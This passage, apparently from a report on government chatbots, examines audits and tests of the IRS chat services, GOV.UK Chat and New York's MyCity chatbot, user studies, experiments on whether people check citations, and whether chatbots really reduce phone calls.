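In June 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the US tax agency, the IRS, published *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*. The report covers a different kind of failure, in the IRS chat services for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. One service is a scripted chatbot, which the IRS introduced in December 2021 and which is separate from the Interactive Tax Assistant that Blank and Osofsky studied. The other is live chat, in which an IRS employee types the replies. People can ask for a live chat at the end of a chatbot session.

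The IRS spent about $7.2 million on the two services in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and made live chat permanent in June 2025 without measuring whether either service worked. Officials had said chatbots reduced demand on phone lines, but they had done no analysis to support this.

The chatbot ended its sessions with a two-question survey on whether the information had helped, followed by a message thanking people and saying that the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve its service. When the auditors asked for the survey results, officials said that they neither collected nor reviewed them.

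The 2018 law on federal websites required agencies to base their digital services on data about users' needs, and in 2019 Congress told the IRS to develop ways of measuring its customer service. As with the plain-language laws, these requirements did not ensure that agencies complied.

The data that managers did receive were unreliable, and managers used the reports without checking them. One report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows no more than three. Of more than 16,000 records that suggested overlapping chats, 193 showed between 4 and 603 at a time. IRS technicians thought that employees were leaving finished chats open, which inflated the count until the software closed them after four hours.

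The auditors tested the chatbot in March 2025. They followed its menus along 206 routes and found responses that needed improvement in 29 of them (14%). Some led to a broken link, and another offered a form to download but didn't explain how to fill it in. The auditors also typed 53 keywords and questions into the search box, and 44 of them (83%) got an inadequate response or none at all. For instance, the chatbot did not recognise "Debit Card" and showed its opening menu again. In some cases it displayed programming code.

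The chatbot was mostly adequate for people who used its menus and nearly useless for people who typed. Spanish speakers had no search box and could use only the menus. Neither percentage is an error rate for the public, because the auditors chose which routes and terms to test, and real users may favour the menus. The faults the auditors describe are gaps and breakages, which are annoying but easy to notice. None of their examples is a confident misstatement of tax law like those Blank and Osofsky found.

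The IRS chatbot doesn't use a current language model, which would have no difficulty with "Debit Card". Officials told the auditors that the agency's AI strategy was on hold indefinitely. The IRS says it has since corrected the broken links and inadequate responses.

The auditors also classed 54% of live chats in 2023 and 2024 as unresolved, but these were conversations with employees, or attempts to have one, rather than with the chatbot. Of the 345,503 unresolved chats, 136,838 ended before an employee joined, perhaps because people got tired of waiting. Another 127,288 ended because somebody left or the connection failed. In the remaining 81,377, the employee told the taxpayer to telephone, perhaps often because the chat system couldn't confirm the taxpayer's identity. Excluding the chats that never reached an employee, about 42% were unresolved.

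Even these counts are approximate, because employees sometimes recorded two outcomes for a single chat, or no outcome at all. The chatbot may have added to the total, since some people presumably asked for an employee after it failed to help them. The IRS has no data on how many did.

### A tax charity tries GOV.UK Chat

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British tax charity, tested GOV.UK Chat in May 2026, the month it officially launched. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers.

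One answer was good. A person with £5,000 of bank interest asked whether they needed to file a tax return. The chatbot explained that savings income requires a return only above £10,000, added that other circumstances might require one too, and described how the tax authority collects the tax when no return is needed.

One answer was wrong. LITRG asked whether capital gains tax, the tax on the increase in value of something a person disposes of, would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot said no. But the law generally treats a gift as if the giver had sold it at market value. If someone bought a house to rent out for £150,000 and gives it to her sister when it is worth £250,000, she receives nothing but makes a taxable gain of about £100,000. If the house had always been her own home, there would usually be nothing to pay, so the right answer depends on facts the chatbot didn't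 have and didn't ask for.

LITRG doesn't say which pages the chatbot used, so the cause of the error is unclear. Gifts to a husband or wife are normally free of the tax, and the model may have applied that exception to a sister. The search may instead have missed the page with the general rule. If no page explained the rule clearly, GOV.UK's content would be at fault.

The third answer was harder to judge. LITRG wrote as someone with a pension of £33,000 and asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment. The government recovers this payment through the tax system from pensioners whose total taxable income is above £35,000. The chatbot began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is correct if the pension is the person's only income. But someone who also has £3,000 in taxable interest has a total of £36,000 and will have to repay it.

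This is nearly the same mistake as in the heating-grant example, where the chatbot compared the limit with only one part of the carer's income. GOV.UK Chat is not supposed to give advice, yet it decided an individual's case without all the facts. It did then suggest checking whether the person's income was over the threshold and linked to the right guidance. LITRG worries that people will stop reading after the first line, which fits what IRS and immigration officials told Blank and Osofsky about how little people read.

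A marker who reads the answer as a whole might pass it as accurate, because it includes the necessary warning. The Canadian experts who mark AI Answers score each sentence separately, so they would probably fail the opening "No". Replacing that with "Not if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less" would fix the problem.

LITRG says its tests of GOV.UK Chat suggested a lower accuracy on tax than the 90% that the Government Digital Service reports across all topics. It says its sample was much smaller but doesn't give the size. If it asked 20 questions, a chatbot with 90% accuracy would give two bad answers on average, which is as many as LITRG describes. The tests are better evidence that GOV.UK Chat can make serious errors on ordinary tax questions than of how often it makes them.

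### What should a chatbot be better than?

Anthony Housefather, one of the MPs who questioned Hogan, asked how Charlie, the tax agency's specialised tool, could be worse than one anybody can use. Another MP asked whether Charlie's score was a concern, and Hogan replied that it was better than phoning. Both exchanges were about Charlie's two correct answers, which looked poor compared with a free AI tool's results but modestly better than the telephone service's.

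Someone about to give away a house needs an answer that is legally correct, not just one as accurate as a telephone agent's, because the tax authority will apply the market-value rule whatever the chatbot said. Checking answers against the law is slow and requires specialists, which may be why two of these three tests were so small.

Checking a chatbot's answer against the source page shows what needs fixing. If GOV.UK explains the rule on gifts properly, engineers should look at the search or the model; otherwise, someone has to rewrite the page. But agreement with the source is a poor measure of success, because a scripted chatbot like Charlie reproduces its prepared text exactly and could score 100% while giving a shopkeeper nothing useful.

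The telephone is a realistic comparison only for people who can get through. In 2024–25, only 18% of the Canadian agency's callers reached an agent within 15 minutes, and the average wait was about 31 minutes. The agency diverted another 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent. For those callers, a chatbot that is right half the time might have been an improvement, if they knew how often it was wrong. But most people who phone want something done about their own account, which Charlie couldn't help with.

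Comparing a chatbot with bad telephone advice also sets a low standard, which an agency could meet by neglecting its telephone service. If the Canadian agency trains its telephone staff properly, the same chatbot that compared well in 2025 could compare poorly a few years later.

General-purpose AI tools keep improving, and those that got five out of six questions right in early 2025 are now several generations old. A government that builds its own chatbot has to keep up with them or explain what else the public gets for the money. It can offer a chatbot that keeps to official pages and that officials can correct, but Charlie's scripts gave it both advantages and it still did worse than the general-purpose tools.

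None of these tests, nor the governments' own trials, compared a chatbot with a well-written page. LITRG advises people to read the guidance behind each answer, which helps only if they can understand it. An audit office could put the same questions to telephone staff, the government's chatbot, a general AI tool and people reading a well-written page. About 200 questions for each would usually be enough to tell 80% accuracy from 90%, and Canada's auditors made nearly that many telephone calls.

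## New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City opened a generative chatbot to the public in autumn 2023, about a year before GOV.UK Chat's first public pilot, and closed it in February 2026. Journalists, the city's auditors and the office that ran it assessed its answers and disagreed about how good the chatbot was.

### One place for every service

In January 2022 the new mayor, Eric Adams, promised a website called MyCity, where New Yorkers could find and apply for any city service without going from agency to agency. A single form would cover several benefits. The first part, an online application for help with childcare costs, opened in March 2023.

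A site for business owners came next. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), Andrew Rigie, who heads a restaurant trade group, described the problem it was meant to solve. A restaurant had to deal with an "alphabet soup" of regulators, each with its own permits, systems and information. The site came with a chatbot, built on Microsoft's AI services, that would give owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages. The city announced both on 16 October 2023, although its auditors date the chatbot's launch to September.

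According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the launch event, business owners would be able to question the chatbot "rather than scan through Web page after Web page". This comes close to claiming that a chatbot can replace well-organised pages.

### Three wrong answers

Reporters from The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, tested the chatbot with questions a business owner or landlord might ask. They published the results with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented, on 29 March 2024 in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*.

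The chatbot told employers that they could keep some of their workers' tips. Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reproduces its answer, which began "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips". The chatbot cited a city payroll page, which says that workers must report their tips to their employer, and concluded from this that the employer could keep some. The page doesn't cover whether employers can keep tips. State law forbids them to demand or accept any part of an employee's tips (New York State Senate, *Section 196-D Gratuities*). Employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage, but that doesn't entitle them to take the money.

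The chatbot also said that landlords don't have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers. New York City bans landlords from turning tenants away because of the source of their income, with a narrow exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The ban dates from 2008, according to Quartz. One reporter once got the right answer, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, the chatbot gave all ten the wrong answer.

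When asked about cash, the chatbot answered "Yes, you can make your restaurant cash-free" and said that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash. The city council had banned cashless shops and restaurants in 2020. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments* page lists the exceptions, which include sales made by phone, post or internet, and businesses with a machine that turns cash into a prepaid card.

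When a housing lawyer tried the chatbot, it said landlords could lock tenants out and charge whatever rent they liked. The Markup found similar errors in other languages. The chatbot's page suggested checking answers against the links provided, but many answers had no links.

The Markup does not say how many questions it asked, so its tests cannot establish an error rate. Rigie said a business owner had told him about inaccuracies before the reporters contacted him, so at least one real user had encountered errors.

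### Disclaimers, fixes and a wider remit

Adams kept the chatbot online and said the city would fix it. Its page had already carried a small note that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* reports that within days the page described the chatbot as a beta product and advised people to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes.

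Other errors surfaced that week. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the chatbot had suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten. According to *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break the law* (Lincoln Daily News), the chatbot still said shops did not have to take cash, and it gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, though it had been $16 since the start of the year.

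New York City's release log for the chatbot lists a change in April 2024 to reduce risky responses and a move to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, in May. The Markup later found that some answers had improved, but that the chatbot seemed to answer fewer kinds of questions.

More than 19,000 people had used the chatbot by September 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024). That month Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told the city council that his office had looked up every time someone asked one of the questions in the press reports. He said there were very few apart from the reported cases, in testimony published as citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). This suggests that few business owners received those particular wrong answers. But the reporters had chosen the questions, so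 the check could not show how well the chatbot answered other users' questions.

Fraser also hoped the chatbot would take simple enquiries away from 311, the city's general information line, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality* (2024). In March 2025 the city added 311's articles to the chatbot's source pages, and the chatbot, previously limited to business, began taking questions about rubbish collection, cash assistance and childcare too.

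### What the auditors found

The city's comptroller, an elected official who audits its agencies, examined the whole MyCity project in an *Audit Report* (2025) published on 30 December. The city had spent more than $100 million on MyCity over about four years, but people still could not apply for several benefits on one form.

Most of the new portals led to websites that already existed. The benefits portal sent people to ACCESS NYC, a 2006 site that the technology office had not improved. The jobs portal began as an existing site with a new name. Business owners could look up requirements on the business portal but had to apply for licences on each agency's own site. Only the childcare portal was clearly an improvement, because it replaced paper applications.

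The auditors also tested the chatbot by asking whether a restaurant could put its rubbish five feet from the property line. It replied that it had no information, but gave a detailed answer when they asked again in the same words. It could not help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered in detail when they changed the end to "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors pointed out that these inconsistencies would be hardest on people with learning disabilities or limited English.

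The auditors then reviewed the technology office's reports. One included 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and it had failed to answer 23, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. That is nearly half, far worse than the 12% of questions that GOV.UK Chat leaves unanswered, but the audit does not explain how the office picked the 48. If staff had selected problem cases for review, the chatbot's usual answer rate would have been higher.

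Most of these failures are refusals, which are less dangerous than telling an employer to take workers' tips. The auditors say they retried questions that the press had reported the chatbot answering wrongly, but their findings don't include whether it now answered questions about tips, vouchers and cash correctly.

### Two sets of figures

The Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran MyCity, rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations. It said the chatbot was 95% to 99% accurate and that negative feedback came to about 2.25% of responses. The auditors put accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% in August 2025, and negative feedback at 71%.

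The feedback figures probably come from the same ratings. In July and August 2025 people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. Those 50 are 71% of the rated answers and about 2.3% of all questions. The office's percentage counts everyone who didn't leave a rating as satisfied, which is plainly wrong. The auditors' percentage covers only the 3% of answers that people rated, and annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating. Still, feedback on Canada's AI Answers was also voluntary, and 65% of it was positive in the third trial, compared with 29% in New York.

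The accuracy figures differ because the office divided by the number of prompts it had "recorded", while the auditors divided by the number of questions people had asked, which was larger. If people ask 100 questions, the system records 92 of them with responses, and 89 of those are accurate, the office would report 97% and the auditors 89%. The auditors do not report what happened to the unrecorded questions. If the chatbot gave no answer to them, the auditors' figure is a fair measure of how many people it helped, but not of how often its answers were wrong. The office also left out answers it had classed as having "Room for Improvement", so even the lower figures may be too high under the British rule that an incomplete answer counts as inaccurate.

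The office complained that the auditors relied on "isolated examples without proportional context", which is a fair point because the auditors did not publish how many questions they asked. It also said, correctly, that generative AI will sometimes give different answers to the same question. But the office's report for August recorded no inconsistent responses, and the auditors found some simply by repeating a question. The auditors recommended structured attempts to make the chatbot fail. The office replied that it already did this, but the only evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

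The office said of the wider project that a one-stop shop "was never intended to replace individual agency website functionalities" and that the auditors had judged a programme built in stages as if it should already be finished. The auditors quoted Adams's own introductory video, which told people they could search and apply for services in one place. The office had a stronger case on childcare, where 81% of applications now came through MyCity. It also said the business site brought hundreds of regulations together, so the city had done some work on its content as well as building a chatbot.

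### The shutdown

Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026 and faced a $12 billion budget gap. At a press conference on 28 January he named the chatbot as something to cut, calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at "around half a million dollars". He acknowledged that this would not close the gap; the cost is about 0.004% of it. A spokesperson told reporters that a member of his transition team had seen the press investigation and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). That account does not include the audit, which was published four weeks earlier.

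Mamdani did not say whether the half a million dollars was a yearly cost or a total. Building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the cost of running it is unclear. If the city was paying half a million a year, each question cost about $38 at the rate of use in summer 2025. Canada's Charlie cost about a Canadian dollar per question.

The chatbot was offline by 4 February. Vice's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* quotes the notice that replaced it, which said that the beta test had ended and directed people to NYC.gov, the city's main website. Business owners therefore went back to searching the city's web pages themselves, which the chatbot was meant to make unnecessary.

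The city still uses AI elsewhere. For example, people can upload a photo to the 311 app, and software will match it to the right service request, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (July 2026). Mamdani has also started hiring technologists so that the city can build more of its own tools. A law passed in 2025 requires a new office to assess the algorithms that agencies use and to handle complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026, but there was no sign of it in July.

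### Was the chatbot covering for bad pages?

Business owners had complained about scattered websites. The city offered them a chatbot, and more than two years later the agencies' sites were still separate. This gives some support to critics who see chatbots as a way to avoid repairing official information. But the chatbot cost roughly half of one percent of what the city spent on MyCity. If anything took money away from improving official web pages, it was the rest of the project, which still sent people to the old sites.

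The wrong answers fit less well with the idea that the chatbot was a substitute for clear official information. Well before the launch, the NYC Commission on Human Rights had published the voucher rule in *Lawful Source of Income Protections* (2022), a fact sheet that names the main voucher schemes. The rules on cash had been in force since October 2020. An owner who found the right page would have got the right answer, so rewriting those pages would not have been the obvious remedy.

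The chatbot may still have failed partly because the city's rules were spread across different departments' websites. It drew on NYC Business pages from the Department of Small Business Services, but the voucher rule was on the human rights commission's site and the cash rule was on the consumer department's. Nobody outside the city government knows whether those pages were among the 2,000. If they weren't, the chatbot's search couldn't have found them, and the mistake was choosing sources by department when the questions involved more than one. Even then, a well-built chatbot would have said that its sources didn't cover the point.

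The answer about tips is the clearest case of a fault in the chatbot because it shows the reasoning. The payroll page was apparently correct about reporting tips, but the chatbot's conclusion does not follow from it. Of the four kinds of error in the heating-grant example, this answer contains two: the chatbot used the wrong passage and misstated what it meant. The $15 minimum wage is the error most likely to have come from an outdated page, but the figure could equally have come from the model's training data.

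A better model would probably have avoided the tips error, and models have improved a lot since 2024, so the case is poor evidence of what a chatbot built today would do with the same 2,000 pages. It also doesn't show whether the city would have merged or rewritten its pages without the chatbot, and nobody tested whether owners would have done better with a good page.

There is also no record of an employer who kept tips, or a landlord who refused a tenant, because the chatbot said it was legal. They would have little reason to come forward. The city's stated policy was to delete the chatbot's data within 30 days, apart from reviewing questions to improve answers, so most of the conversations that could have identified them may no longer exist.

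## Studies of users: who asks, who checks and whether calls fall

New York never found out what people did with its chatbot's answers. Researchers elsewhere have interviewed chatbot users, read their conversations and run experiments on whether people check the answers. Most of the chatbots in this research are scripted, and the experiments on checking used general-purpose language models rather than government chatbots.

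Until recently, there was little evidence about how people use government chatbots. Cortés-Cediel, Segura-Tinoco and colleagues (2023), in *Trends and challenges of e-government chatbots*, searched three research databases and found 52 relevant papers. Of the chatbots in those papers, 67% were prototypes, 15% were proposals and 18% had been deployed. About ten papers evaluated chatbots that public bodies were already running, and only one of these used logs of what users had typed. The others used interviews, questionnaires and laboratory tests. Researchers had no agreed measures and mostly asked whether a chatbot worked and whether people liked it.

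### Short questions and borrowed trust

Norway has since produced some of the best evidence on chatbots in everyday use. *User Interactions With a Municipality Chatbot* (2023) covers 2,663 real conversations in six municipalities. The researchers judged 68% of the chatbot's replies relevant. In 66% of conversations, the chatbot offered help that the person probably used, so about a third seem to have achieved little. A relevant reply can still be wrong, and the researchers had to guess from the text whether people used the help.

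People who typed brief, businesslike messages were more likely to get a relevant reply. This favours people used to search engines over those who explain their whole situation, as they would to a clerk. How a municipality presented the chatbot also affected how people wrote to it, so designers can reduce the problem. A current language model should handle long messages much better, if the service accepts them.

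Abbas, Følstad and Bjørkli (2022), in *Chatbots as Part of Digital Government Service Provision*, interviewed 15 users of Kommune-Kari, a scripted chatbot that about 100 Norwegian municipalities share. It handles about a million conversations a year and matches each message to one of 6,000 intents. Most interviewees had found other chatbots disappointing but said this one exceeded their expectations. They liked using it to find their way around the municipality's website and to ask simple questions.

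Users expected less from the chatbot on personal questions. One person asked when the municipality would collect waste paper from a particular address and got a link to the collection calendar. Another felt that the chatbot returned the same links as an ordinary search. People often compared the chatbot with the website and Google, and several said they would stop using it if it didn't save time.

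Most of them trusted the chatbot because they trusted the municipality. One said, "This is public information from the municipality, so I assume that it is correct." That assumption is safer with a scripted chatbot than with a generative one, although both appear under the same municipal logo.

Norwegian users seem to know that they are talking to a machine with limits. *The Human Likeness of Government Chatbots* (2023) draws on interviews with 16 users and 18 municipal staff, and on more than 2,600 conversations. It finds little confusion between the chatbot and a human adviser. But a user who knows that a program is answering can still believe it when it gives the wrong income limit.

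Users of Atlanta's 311 chatbot, which takes non-emergency requests such as mending potholes, had more basic complaints. In *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025) analysed 144 comments from a survey that users saw after each conversation, and interviewed 16 people. The chatbot looked for keywords, then made people confirm their request by choosing from long lists. One user wrote, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" Another had to report a sidewalk problem as a street problem before the chatbot would open a case.

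### Who is missing

None of these studies can show which groups a chatbot serves badly. Abbas and colleagues' participants were aged 24 to 66, and all had already emailed their municipality or visited its website. They also used the chatbot at the researchers' request in the week before the interview. Zhou and colleagues recruited through neighbourhood meetings and social media, so they mostly reached people who take an interest in local affairs. Eleven of their 16 interviewees had used the 311 service more than five times. Only four interviewees were over 60, too few to generalise about older people.

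People without internet access, and those who gave up on the website years ago, don't appear in a chatbot's logs or its satisfaction survey. To find them, researchers would have to sample from everyone entitled to a service, or from people waiting at a public counter, and ask how they had tried to get information.

Chatbot errors plausibly fall on the people least able to spot them. Blank and Osofsky expect automated tools to attract people who cannot afford a lawyer or tax adviser, UNC School of Law reports. An accountant may recognise a wrong answer about capital gains, but a first-time landlord probably won't. Blank and Osofsky did not survey users, so their view of who uses the tools is an inference.

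Researchers have studied language and digital skill even less. Some of the Norwegian interviewees cared whether the chatbot understood typing errors and dialect words, and a few found it hard to know which words to use. Official teams publish little that would help. The published results of the Canadian trials give accuracy separately for English and French, but neither they nor those of the British pilots are broken down by age or disability.

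### Chat windows, high zoom and screen readers

Content Design London says that chat windows cause particular problems for some people with low vision, even before they ask a question. These users may enlarge a page so much that only a small part of it fits on the screen. If a chat window opens over that part, they may not realise that they are in a chat. They can also lose functions they depend on, such as the browser's "find" command, which lets them jump to a word without searching the whole enlarged page.

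For blind people, the trouble is often with how new messages arrive. A new message can interrupt whatever their screen reader was reading. It is just as bad if the page doesn't alert the screen reader, because the user can't tell whether an answer has arrived. Nor can they see an animation showing that the chatbot is working.

Designers can fix much of this. When GDS moved GOV.UK Chat into the app, it made sure that the question box still worked with enlarged text and that iPhone and Android screen readers could announce the character limit. GDS did not report how many disabled people had tested the result or how well it worked for them.

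Several of the Norwegian users wanted the chatbot moved from the bottom corner of the screen to somewhere more prominent, while Content Design London objects to windows that pop up over the text. A clearly linked page for the chatbot would satisfy both better than a bigger pop-up.

A chatbot that works with a screen reader could help a person who struggles with a crowded website, because one short answer is quicker to listen to than a long page. But she is no better off if the answer sends her to a scanned form that her software can't read.

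### Do people check the sources?

Government chatbots include links in their answers so that users can catch some of the errors. Two experiments measured how often people follow such links, and in both, most people did not.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. They randomly assigned participants to get answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and others were irrelevant ones taken from a different participant's question.

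Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, although relevant ones raised trust more. One citation raised trust as much as five. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%, and more than half of those who saw citations never checked one. Those who did check trusted the answers less. They may have been suspicious to begin with or disliked what they found.

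*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on whether links protect people from wrong answers. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a language model. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included three links. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so anyone who read them had a good chance of noticing a wrong answer.

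| What people saw | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Links helped people reject wrong answers, most clearly when there was no explanation. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong. GOV.UK Chat gives both links and explanations. People who were given both (bottom row) accepted wrong answers almost as often as correct ones.

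The figures for wrong answers are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so a wrong answer from the model often matched what people already thought. The differences between the rows are more informative than the 77%.

People opened at least one link in 22% to 28% of the tasks that offered links. They were no more likely to do so when the answer was wrong, which makes sense because a fluent wrong answer gives no sign that it needs checking. The rate was higher than in Ding and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because these participants had to submit their own answer instead of just rating one.

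The same experiment offers some evidence on whether people stop reading after the first sentence, as the tax charity LITRG feared they would with GOV.UK Chat's answer about winter fuel payments. Three of the model's wrong answers contradicted themselves. One began with the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Participants did better on these answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations, so at least some of them read on and noticed the contradiction. But they were paid, and the researchers excluded anyone who rushed or failed an attention check. Someone distracted and rushing to meet a benefits deadline may read less carefully, or more carefully because money is at stake.

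Neither experiment tested a warning. GOV.UK Chat shows new users a warning on an opening screen, but GDS has not published how many people go on to open the links. GDS learned from feedback that the chatbot seemed more capable than people expected of a government service, and tried to avoid overstating the chatbot's abilities in the design. Good writing and a trusted logo may shape people's expectations more than a screen they saw once.

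In both experiments, participants could find the truth by checking beyond the answer they were given. But when the official page is wrong, as in one version of the heating-grant example, a user who follows the link only becomes more confident in the error.

### What Canadians said they would trust

Before its public trials of AI Answers, the Canadian government surveyed visitors to Canada.ca for a study published in February 2025. The Canadian Digital Service invited 3% of people using the site during two weeks of July 2024, and 1,513 people in Canada took part. They looked at pictures of web pages and chose the one they trusted most.

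Much of the study concerned what it called "AI citations", which were labels disclosing that AI had produced some text or an image, not links to a source page. For text, 68% of participants trusted a labelled version more than the same passage without a label. This is weaker support for disclosure than it appears, because participants had first picked their favourite of three labels, and the researchers then compared that favourite with no label. One of the labels also said that experts had reviewed and modified the text. Many people commented that they valued this, so some may have been choosing human review instead of disclosure.

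A label on a generative chatbot can't honestly say that experts have checked its answer, because no expert reads the answer before the user does. It could say that experts review samples of the answers, but nobody knows whether the public would find that as reassuring.

With images, labels had the opposite effect: 22% trusted the labelled image most, 40% trusted both equally, and the rest trusted the unlabelled one most. One of the images merely looked as if AI had made it. The Canadian Digital Service concluded that AI does little to improve trust in the website but can damage that trust.

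The study also showed people three chat tools responding to someone who wanted to know when a passport would arrive. Of those surveyed, 47% trusted a Canada.ca chatbot most, 20% Google's and 10% Microsoft's Bing, while 23% trusted all three equally. The Canadian Digital Service calls the 47% a majority, though it is slightly less than half. The comparison also favoured the government's version, a mock-up that asked when the person had applied and then linked to the page for checking an application, while the commercial tools gave general guidance. People may have trusted the mock-up as much for the better conversation as for the official name.

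These were opinions about screenshots, from people already on a government website. They suggest that the public would be inclined to trust an official chatbot. Since people seldom check sources, that trust makes accurate answers more important.

### Emma and the telephone

Agencies often justify a chatbot by saying it will reduce calls. When USCIS (2015), the US immigration service, launched Emma, it explained that its call centres received many general questions that people could resolve online. According to a University of Notre Dame article on Emma, the centres received more than a million calls a month, most of them about information already on the website.

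Emma became one of the most heavily used chatbots in the US government but did not substantially reduce calls to the agency, as the agency acknowledged in a podcast interview in January 2020. Emma had become another way to get the kind of information people also got by phone, and staff had not been able to move on to harder cases as planned. The Notre Dame article credits Emma with easing the strain on staff, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's own account.

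Later figures don't show a fall either. In fiscal year 2021 the contact centre took 14.6 million calls, according to HSToday, while 12 million people put questions to Emma. Staff also handled 852,000 live chats, which people could reach through Emma. The pandemic disrupted immigration offices in that period, so calls might have been even higher without the chatbot, but nobody ran a comparison to find out.

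The result was disappointing partly because many people phone about their own case, and Emma did not identify its users. USCIS suggested that it might have to verify users' identities so that the chatbot could give personal answers. A better-written page about processing times would have the same limitation, because it would not show what has happened to an individual applicant's file.

People may also still phone when a chatbot is available. In Aalborg, Denmark, young people who tried a prototype chatbot about moving home said they would phone with a complicated question, or after more than five exchanges with it, according to a North Sea Region publication. *Chatbot as a Channel in Government Service Delivery*, a case study of two Norwegian chatbots, finds that people's choice of channel depends on their motivation, experience and trust, and on how the agency steers them.

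Evidence from other agencies is mixed. *Researchers Examine How AI Chatbots Are Shaping Government Operations* (Parker, 2026) describes University at Albany researchers' interviews with officials from 22 US state agencies that use chatbots. Some agencies reported fewer calls and emails, but others saw people move between channels, and the overall effect on workload was unclear. Officials more consistently said that they learned from chatbot logs which words people used and which information was missing, and several agencies revised their web pages as a result.

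Google's *Business Messages helps North Carolina courthouse reduce call volume by 37%* reports a more impressive result, but Google was promoting its own product. The courthouse also adopted the service during the pandemic, when call volume could have changed for many other reasons. Auditors found that the IRS had no analysis to support its claim that chatbots reduced demand on its phone lines.

Atlanta's figures show how easily a city could wrongly credit a chatbot with reducing requests through other channels. Between 2023 and 2024, the chatbot's monthly cases rose from 836 to 1,069, and its share of all 311 requests rose from 1.79% to 2.58%. Those percentages imply that requests through all other channels fell by about 5,500 a month, from about 45,900 to 40,400. The chatbot took only 233 more cases a month, so something else must explain nearly all of the fall, unless thousands of people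 got an answer from the chatbot and never needed to open a case.

None of these sources compares the number of calls an agency received with the number it would have received without the chatbot. They therefore provide no good measure of how many calls chatbots prevent, only reports from users, officials and vendors.

### Failure demand

Even a reliable fall in calls would need interpreting. The management writer John Seddon uses the term "failure demand" for contacts caused by an organisation's failure to do something, or to do it properly. One example is the Canadian pensioner who had to ask why a state pension still came by cheque. Another is anyone who phones USCIS because she can't find or understand a rule on its website.

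A chatbot can handle that kind of contact more cheaply than a person can, but it does not fix the failure that caused it. If a confusing page leads 1,000 people a month to phone and a chatbot then answers 600 of them, the agency will record 600 fewer calls, though the page will be just as confusing. Rewriting the page might prevent most of the 1,000 questions, but a count of chatbot conversations would then make the agency look less busy and its chatbot less popular.

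Calls to staff also fall when callers give up. *Walled Off*, a report by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), cites USCIS data from April 2020 showing that nearly 25% of callers abandoned the call before they reached a person. They first had to get through an automated menu with a long series of prompts and at least one recorded message. The menu may not offer a person at all if a self-service option exists, according to *How to Make Your Communication with the USCIS Contact Center More Effective*. Adding a chatbot or an online tool can therefore reduce the calls that staff receive without helping callers.

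Even callers who get through don't always get help. In a fiscal 2019 survey of USCIS contact centre users, reported by the Partnership for Public Service, 67.6% agreed that their need had been addressed. Some of the others presumably phoned again, and each repeat call counted as new demand.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a chatbot can help many people without changing the number of calls staff answer. Tennessee's Department of Safety and Homeland Security gets between 3,000 and 5,000 calls a day and can answer only about 1,000, according to Apolitical. Suppose it gets 4,000, and a chatbot meets the needs of 1,000 of those callers. Staff will still answer 1,000 calls, but they will reach one in three of the remaining callers instead of one in four.

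An agency therefore needs to know what happened to the people who didn't call. The British and Canadian trials did not check whether chatbot users later phoned, visited an office or abandoned their claim, or whether they received what they were entitled to. Such a check would have to come weeks after the conversation, because a wrong answer can delay a call. If a chatbot wrongly tells the carer in the heating-grant example that she qualifies, she has no reason to ring the agency until it turns her down.

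## Benchmarks of general-purpose assistants on government questions

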